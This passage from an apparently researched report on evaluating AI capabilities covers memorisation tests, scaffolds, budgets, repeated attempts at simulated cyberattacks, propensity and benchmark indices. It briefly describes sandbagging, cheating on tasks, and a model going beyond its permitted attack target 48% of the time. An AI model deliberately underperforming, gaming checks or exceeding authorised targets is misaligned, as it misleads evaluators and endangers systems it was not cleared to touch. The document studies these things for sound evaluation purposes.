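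The model told to answer 57 fails the first part. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer will usually change when only the wording does. The model whose prompt supplies the answer also fails, provided that the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and leaves the supplied answer alone. An output can pass both parts and still be wrong, because a model can attempt a task and fail.

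These two checks aren't enough. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782, change its answer when the numbers changed, and ignore changes in wording, so it would pass both checks for trying to add. Harding and Sharadin require addition to explain the output better than rival explanations do, so the evaluator has to look for questions where the explanations predict different answers. For example, replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792.

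Their full procedure has five steps. For two-digit addition it might run like this:

1. The evaluator defines the task and draws many questions, say 200 pairs of two-digit numbers. An answer counts as correct only if it equals the sum.
2. The evaluator chooses several sets of background conditions: a bare question, a prompt that leaves room for working, and a prompt that begins with the instruction to answer 57.
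3. The model answers all 200 questions in each set of conditions.
4. The evaluator checks whether each output is directed at addition, using a test fixed in advance, and discards the outputs that fail it.
5. The evaluator calculates the success rate on the outputs that remain. If the model succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions, it can add two-digit numbers. If it does so in none, it can't.

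The results might look like the invented figures below.

| Conditions | Outputs kept | Correct, of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 190 of 200 | 171 (90%) |
| Room for working | 198 of 200 | 196 (99%) |
| Told to answer 57 | 0 of 200 | No evidence |

The second row is enough to conclude that the model can add, even though the bare question gave a lower score. Concluding that a model lacks a capability is harder, because an evaluator can try only a few of the possible conditions, and the model might succeed in an untested one.

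Carro and colleagues adopted this definition in their framework for evaluators, but other researchers use simpler ones. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score over many questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. A model that adds perfectly with one of ten prompts and never with the other nine averages only 10%, but Harding and Sharadin would say that it can add. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls such an ability "latent", meaning that prompting or steering can bring it out, whereas an "absent" one needs further training.

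The simpler definition also leaves out half of the behavioural test, which is checking whether the answer changes when the problem does. The car-wash question shows why this matters. GPT-OSS-120B answered it correctly every time, but its preference for driving still rose and fell with the distance.

### Word overlap and a memorised dataset

The best-known case of success by coincidence is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, then one of the best language models, got 84% right on the standard test. The researchers suspected that it was using a shortcut, judging that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the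 wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

The standard training data did little to steer a model away from the shortcut, since 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a new test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The word-overlap shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Guessing would score 50% in every cell of the table.

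| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if … | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the first | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | 98% | 16% |

Average scores obscure the problem less on the new test than on the standard one, but they still obscure it. BERT gave the same answer almost every time, yet its overall accuracy of about 55% might suggest that it was guessing. People also found the new test harder than the standard one, but they made about as many errors in one half as in the other, so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

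McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100%. But it hadn't always learned the general rule. In one experiment they left out the passive examples where the second sentence followed from the first, but kept those where it didn't. The retrained model got all of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned that the answer for a passive sentence is always no. It did well on some other kinds of sentence it hadn't been trained on.

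Memorisation produced a similar false impression in a test of causal reasoning. The Tübingen dataset has 108 pairs of quantities, and the task is to say which quantity in each pair causes the other. GPT-4 did well on it, but Harding and Sharadin report that Kıcıman and colleagues, who ran the test, also found that the model had memorised most of the dataset. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't imply an ability to infer causes, and points out that the dataset's creators didn't guarantee that all the answers were correct. Unlike a model that had memorised the answers, one that worked out the causes itself would sometimes disagree with a faulty answer key.

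### Rewording the questions for newer models

Finding a test question on the internet doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. According to earlier research cited in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), a text has to appear more than 100 times in the training data before a model reliably memorises it. Outsiders can rarely check the training data, so researchers in recent studies have changed the questions and measured how far scores fall.

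Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and gave them to six models. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points with new wording, and by 7.0 when the questions described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. This is weak evidence, partly because a single model's score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. One model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which looks more like a scoring fault than a lack of knowledge. The paper also gives the fall for indirect wording as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another.

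GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, also gained the most from the rewording, at 8.9 points. It may have phrased the questions in a way that made them easier for itself, so a better test would use human writers or a model that isn't being tested.

Reddy and Karmakar also hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the models to write it out. Knowing the subject is little help in recalling the exact words of a wrong option, yet on average the models reproduced it exactly in 14.2% of cases. Some of these matches may not come from memorisation, because some wrong options are easy to guess from the others, as when the visible ones are 10, 20 and 30. Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it includes cases in which a model filled in a missing word of the question, which a good reader can often do from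 context.

The results for code are more consistent. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asked seven models to predict the output of programs, then rewrote the tasks so that the logic stayed the same but the code and the expected outputs changed. Every model's first-attempt accuracy fell, by between 3.0 and 8.8 points. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%, and GPT-4.1-Mini from 66.6% to 58.8%. The models kept 83% to 94% of their original accuracy, so memory of the original programs can't explain most of their success. Memory may not explain the whole drop either, since unfamiliar code can be harder to follow. But the models also had trouble noticing when a rewritten program contained something invalid, which suggests that they sometimes relied on the familiar pattern instead of the actual code.

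*MemoReason* (2026) helps to separate the effects of memory from those of unfamiliar names. Nine models answered questions about documents in which the researchers had replaced real names with invented ones, which changed the right answer to some of the questions. If the invented names only made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen whether or not the answer had changed. All nine models did significantly worse on the questions whose answer had changed, but only three did on the rest. Memory of the real facts probably helps models when it agrees with the document and misleads them when it doesn't, though the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

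Evaluators can also keep the wording unchanged and compare a model's scores on questions it can reconstruct from memory with its scores on those it can't. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for 12 models and three sets of medical questions. The models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without a list of options. Those questions may also concern better-known diseases, so part of the gap could come from ordinary medical knowledge. The study also found that when only the larger of two related models got a question right, the question tended to be one it was less familiar with, so larger models don't seem to score higher because they memorised more of the test.

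New questions avoid the problem of rewording. In *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark built from published biological screening experiments, models did worse on the newest experiments. Gemini 3 Pro did better on frequently cited experiments, and the number of citations explained most of the apparent effect of an experiment's age. *AssayBench* interprets this as a sign of memorisation, because training data is more likely to include discussions of highly cited work. But the leading models still outperformed the others on the newest experiments, so memorisation can't be their only advantage.

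Some models keep most of their accuracy when problems are reworded. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models usually solved more than 70% of reworded problems even without writing out their reasoning, and that one model solved close to 100% in English and German when it could write it out. A problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 12% chance on each attempt would solve about 72%. The result is therefore good evidence against pure memorisation but little evidence of reliability.

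Rewording is also useful for checking failures. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. When 50 cases of that kind were reworded, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% (one fewer failure) and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76% (four more). The original wording therefore doesn't explain most of these failures.

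Together, the studies suggest that memorised or familiar material often adds several points to a score, and that most of the score remains without it. This matters more to a buyer comparing two systems three points apart than to one who wants to know whether a system can do the task at all.

### Tasks that can't be reworded

The second half of the behavioural test can't be applied to tasks where every change of wording matters, such as translation. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and also that it is often unclear how much rewording would rule out memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact recall that usually survives only small changes in wording. By that definition, a model might still recall a memorised answer after a light paraphrase, but a heavy paraphrase might make the question harder.

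The objection counts more against the behavioural test than the definition, because Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to find the best explanation of an output. An evaluator who can't reword a text for translation can instead choose one published after the model's training ended. If the model translates it as well as older texts of similar difficulty, memory is a poor explanation of its success.

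### Different methods, identical answers

No test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same output. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations. The other calculates it from d = ½gt², where g is gravitational acceleration and t is time. The table scores higher on a particular test (83% correct against 76%) because the equation ignores air resistance, but only the equation represents how distance depends on time.

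The table would soon fail on new questions, since it has no entries for times that nobody measured. But if users only ask about times in the table, and air resistance is too small to matter, the two systems can behave identically, and for many buyers that is harmless. Harding and Sharadin say that Kevin might do good work for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has memorised, and that someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly be said to detect forgeries. They call an ability that holds only where the model will be used "deployment-specific".

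Where the method matters, they propose looking inside the model. An evaluator might find the part of the network that represents the number 23 during an addition, change it to represent 24, and check whether the answer rises by one. This intervention is needed to show that the network uses the information, since a classifier like the one Tsiokos trained can show only that the network contains it.

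This reply is sound for small calculations in models whose weights are public. It helps much less with the leading commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't examine, or with abilities such as legal argument, for which nobody knows what internal process to look for. It also wouldn't satisfy those who think understanding requires something beyond the right internal process, such as conscious experience.

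### Discarded outputs

Discarding outputs because the model was "not trying" could excuse any failure. A company whose model got half its sums wrong might claim that the model was doing something else on that half. To prevent this, Harding and Sharadin require the evaluator to decide in advance how to test whether the model is trying. They also advise caution about claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest examining its internal states in such cases.

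When measuring a capability, it is often right to discard refusals, because a model may decline to write a phishing email that it could write very well. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on people's preferences mostly changes how often a model attempts such things and has little effect on how well it does them when it tries. Someone assessing the danger should therefore set refusals aside and look for a prompt that gets past them. But a company that needs the model to answer customers should count every refusal as a failure. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries as a separate figure, which is useful for both purposes.

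Extreme cases of refusal create a problem for the definition. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, it would seem odd to say that the model still had the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could, if necessary, count only actions that the model has a real probability of taking. No current training method is known to be that thorough, so evaluators don't need to resolve this problem yet.

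Fixing the test in advance prevents evaluators from inventing excuses after seeing the results, but the rule for which outputs count can still be biased. Correct answers tend to stay the same when a question is reworded, whereas a model that makes a mistake in a calculation may give a different wrong answer each time. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sums right in both wordings and gives two different wrong answers to each of the other 40. An evaluator who discards answers that change with the wording would drop those 40 and report a success rate of 60 out of 60, despite having fixed the rule in advance and kept most of the outputs.

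Because the definition depends on the best explanation of an output, a better rule is to discard a wrong answer only when another activity explains it better, such as refusing, repeating a number from the prompt or multiplying instead of adding. A garbled sum is still best explained as a failed attempt to add. The evaluator should also report the success rate over all the questions next to the rate over the outputs kept. For this model the rates would be 60% and 100%, a gap large enough that readers should check which outputs were discarded.

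## How attempts, budget and help change what a system can do

The ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in September 2026. It had tested the model in a different scaffold each time.

### Two scaffolds, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by experimenting, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play them, and it scores a system by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number they needed. Finishing a game by blind trial and error therefore earns a lower score.

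In the Standard scaffold, every company's model gets the same simple interface and selects which notes to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

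| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (cost) | With OpenAI's features (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The model did better and cost less with OpenAI's features at an effort setting of none than in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. In the Standard scaffold, it probably used much of its budget to redo reasoning it had already done.

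GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other models tested in the Standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard scaffold. This made Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, when it was eight times as high in the same scaffold.

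The 99.9% result is better evidence of what the model can do, because the model played the games efficiently once it kept its earlier reasoning. A customer can expect similar performance only from a product that also keeps the reasoning. The result applies only to games with fixed rules and a definite aim, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general human ability.

ARC Prize also looked at a scaffold in which the model could write and run code. In a maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols. The human players had no code or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

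### A budget of $300 per problem

Money can matter as much as the scaffold. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems in mathematics, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean before spending $300 or working for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

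Even this small score depends on the spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers' software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, each attempt could cost nearly twice the intended amount. One attempt disproved a conjecture from 1931 about sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same total. The conjecture was perhaps the oldest of Erdős's open problems, but the attempt had cost $405 at the real prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. With a limit of $500, the model would have scored 4%.

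They also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varied scaffolds. Over all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. That is at least $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. The benchmark score of two is fair for comparing the five models, since they all had the same budget, but the total of five solved problems is more relevant to whether Astra can solve such problems at all.

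It may be able to solve some of the other 63 problems, since some failures may have come from having to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts.

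Epoch published its failures, which is unusual. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained solutions to at least 372 of the 4,000 problems it had given its agents, or about 9%. OpenAI released no data on which problems the agents failed to solve. Nobody can compare the 9% with Epoch's 3% without knowing how hard the problems were or how often the agents tried each one.

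### At least once and every time

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

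Suppose a system's true success rate on a task is 30% and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000.

For misuse, the 97% matters more, because an attacker who only needs to break into a network once can ignore the failures. It also matters in harmless work where failures do little damage and a success is easy to recognise. A mathematician who checks proofs in Lean can throw away nine bad ones and keep the tenth. But a company that wants an agent to run its payroll every month needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time, since one failure can be expensive and may go unnoticed.

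Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the success rate is 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to about half. If it is 65%, the chance of all ten attempts succeeding is about 1%. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence that the model wasn't dependable at this task, but weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could succeed by trying again.

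The calculation also assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable in AISI's simulation, where nobody defended the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first attempt and block the others.

A score averaged over different tasks needs more careful interpretation, because the system may have a different chance of success on each. GPT-6 Astra solved one Erdős problem in 6 of 6 attempts and another in 4 of 4. It solved three more in 2 of 4, 1 of 3 and 1 of 3 attempts. It solved none of 56 others in a total of 172 attempts. Repeated attempts helped with the three it sometimes solved, made no difference to the two it always solved, and had not yet helped with the 56.

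An older result shows how far off the simple calculation can be. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs. It solved 8 in at least one run, so it solved 4 in both. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have been expected to solve about 11 in at least one run and fewer than one in both. To measure how much a system gains from repeated attempts, an evaluator has to run every task several times and record each task's results separately.

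By December 2026 the newest models were much more consistent at network attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so. At 95% confidence, 12 successes in a row rule out a true success rate below 78%, but it would take 299 in a row to rule out a rate below 99%.

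GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists conditions that made this attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

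### Why "cannot" needs more evidence than "can"

Harding and Sharadin's definition implies that finding one set of conditions in which a model reliably succeeds at a task is enough to show that it can do the task. Saying that it can't means that it wouldn't reliably succeed under any conditions, including those nobody has tried.

Failures are weak evidence even under a single set of conditions. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5%:

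p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If a system fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100 failed attempts, it could be as high as 3%. The Erdős problems that remained unsolved in Epoch's repeated attempts were tried only about three times each, so the true success rate on any one of them could be as high as 63%.

Even a 3% success rate per attempt gives an attacker who tries 100 times a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, an evaluator needs to see about 58 failures, and no successes, for every attempt the attacker might make. For 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 failures.

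More attempts don't help if a model is tested under the wrong conditions. Elicitation is the search for the conditions in which a model performs best, and poor elicitation can make a model seem unable to do something it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, the model solved all six levels. Before July, an evaluator could have repeated the official test many times and wrongly concluded, with great confidence, that no leading model could get past the first level.

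A small budget can hide an ability in the same way. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its later Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

A system can fail a test because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on a site with industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model with the same name, and it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

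People may also build better tools for a model after it is tested. In its SWE-bench comparison, the UK AI Security Institute found that the strongest new models in a bare set-up had not matched the best agents built on the previous generation. A test of a bare model can therefore miss abilities that it will have once someone writes a good scaffold for it.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In the institute's tests up to 2025, models could sometimes do this when prompted to, but the institute found no evidence that they did it unprompted. If a model did hold back, a thousand failures would be no more informative than ten, because they would all have the same cause. Successes also need checking, because cheating can make a system seem able to do longer tasks than it can.

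### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A model that holds back has the capability but tends not to use it. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure propensity separately from capability because the two affect success differently.

A more capable system is more likely to succeed at a task. In the starting model, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

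Too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A reckless system would choose the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one would choose the certain $10, even if both could calculate the averages correctly.

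They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A makes the peak equal to 1. In the gambling example, θ is risk aversion and the limits are −3 and 1. The basic slope is set to 1, and the full formula makes it steeper for narrow ranges. A system at −1 then always chooses well, one at 1 does so about half the time, and one at 3 does so about 4% of the time.

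To test the method, the researchers pushed models from six families towards opposite extremes of four propensities, such as avoiding risk and answering questions they don't know the answer to. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and combining capability and propensity gave better predictions than using either alone. The researchers made the test questions easy so that mistakes would reflect tendencies more than ability, but the two are harder to separate in ordinary work.

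The distinction matters when a company reports that a model doesn't do something harmful. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is good news about its tendencies in this test, but it doesn't show that the model can't attack other targets. Its success on Zero Energy suggests that it could, and different instructions or further training might change how often it does.

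### When a claim of inability is justified

AISI's results justify saying that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Zero Energy with the scaffold and budget that AISI gave it. They don't justify saying that the model can't break into a well-defended network. To make the stronger claim, an evaluator would need:

- enough independent attempts to show that the success rate is below the level that matters, given how many attempts a user or attacker could make
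- a serious effort to make the model succeed, with several prompts and scaffolds and a budget raised until more spending stopped helping
- records showing that the model failed because it lacked the ability in question, and not because of a refusal, a broken tool or an unrelated obstacle
- results on easier versions of the task.

The easier versions show how far the system is from success. After a small improvement to its scaffold, a model that regularly reaches the last step of an attack before failing is more likely to complete the whole attack than one that can't complete the first few steps even with hints. The easier versions may also reveal that a model is holding back, if it fails at them but succeeds at harder tasks that need the same skills.

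Even a well-supported claim should name the model version and the date, and the evaluator should repeat the test when a new version or a much better scaffold appears. The size of the margin to leave depends on how much harm a mistaken "cannot" would cause. A firm that wrongly decides an agent can't do its bookkeeping misses out on some savings, whereas a government that wrongly decides a model can't help with a serious attack may leave people unprotected.

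Some claims that a system can't do something rest on how it is built, so they don't require repeated attempts to verify. In Epoch's tests, the agents couldn't look up a new proof online because their software had no network access. This limit came from the system rather than the model, so it would disappear if someone connected the same model to the internet or if the isolation failed.

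## One general ability or several

Suppose an evaluator gives two models a test of 50 arithmetic questions and 50 clock-reading questions. Model A gets 30 of each right. Model B gets all 50 arithmetic questions right but only 10 of the clock questions. Both score 60%, but a shop adding up receipts should choose B, and a museum reading the time from photographs of old clocks should choose A. The overall score is a fair comparison only for someone whose work is split evenly between arithmetic and clock reading.

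Even then the average can mislead, because some tasks need both skills. To tell a traveller how long is left until the 15:10 train, a model must read the station clock and then subtract. If the two steps succeed or fail independently, A gets the answer right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and B only 20% (1.0 × 0.2).

Reporting two scores solves the problem for this test, but each score may hide further differences. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites results on the mathematics benchmark MATH in which an overall score of 54% combined topic scores ranging from 27% to 74%. Dividing abilities further leads to a long list, such as the 14 domains and 91 subskills proposed in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026). Measuring each subskill with a standard error of five percentage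 points would take up to 100 questions, or up to 9,100 for all 91. Ready-made tests may also be scarce, since six of the 14 domains appeared in fewer than 2% of the 15,934 research papers that Fang and colleagues classified.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a way to infer a system's ability from its answers while accounting for the difficulty of the questions. Psychologists developed it for educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from its formula for the probability of a correct answer, P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, a is the slope, and σ turns the result into a probability.

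If a system has an ability of 1 and the questions have a slope of 1, its chance of success is σ(1) = 73% on a question of difficulty 0 and σ(−1) = 27% on a question of difficulty 2.

The evaluator sees only the answers, so a computer has to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. This can work even when systems took different tests, if some took both. Suppose one model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and all slopes are 1. Its ability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the tests are two units apart. If a second model scores 50% on the hard test and a third scores 73% on the easy test, the second is more able despite its lower score.

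With a single ability, the formula can't describe models A and B from the opening example. If slopes are positive, a system with a higher θ is more likely to answer each question correctly. B would therefore need a higher θ than A to explain the arithmetic results and a lower one to explain the clock results.

Evaluators face the same difficulty when they try to put people and AI models on one scale. People read clocks far better than the best model in the AI Index, while the best models of 2025 outscored specialists on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions. Item response theory can include several abilities at once, but the evaluator must then estimate more numbers from the same answers.

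### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates models on one general ability, using their results on whole benchmarks. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard for older models. The index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

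Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score takes the place of the probability of answering one question. Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

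| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is informative over a much wider range. On ARC-AGI, a model goes from failing most of the puzzles to solving most of them within 13 points.

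A point on the index has an exact meaning only in relation to a benchmark's slope, α. If a model's expected score on the benchmark is s, a gain of ten points on the index multiplies s/(1 − s) by e^(10α), which is slightly more than 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. This factor is the same whether the model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150, and Epoch AI calls the scale linear in this sense.

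The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have set them at 0 and 1 without changing any predictions. GPT-5 is therefore not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Equal gains on the index also needn't correspond to equal gains on other measures. When Epoch launched the index, for example, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

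Epoch reports a 90% credible interval for each model except the two anchors, whose values are fixed by definition. If the statistical model is right, the interval contains the true value with 90% probability. The intervals don't account for the possibility that one ability isn't enough to describe how the models differ. Even if A and B both had narrow intervals around the same value, a buyer wouldn't know how well either one reads clocks.

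Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field, so it calculates separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

Combining benchmarks doesn't remove their faults. Developers can train models to do well on popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of models with public weights do this more aggressively. Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch tries to limit this selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report poor results as well as good ones.

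### Why benchmark scores rise together

One number can summarise a model well only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* explains, psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this kind of correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

Epoch AI found strong rank correlations between AI benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as those from the same category (0.68 against 0.79).

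A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks, so it looks like a general ability.

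In the second sum, tests in which agents operate computers had positive weights, while video understanding and the hardest mathematics had negative weights. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the sum "Claudiness". The sum was only borderline statistically significant. Epoch had also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

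*ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies that used factor analysis, a related method. One found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other found only one. The results of these methods depend on which models and benchmarks the researcher includes, so the number of factors in one dataset may not be a lasting fact about AI systems.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the correlations. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Or they may have many separate abilities that improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models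 did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

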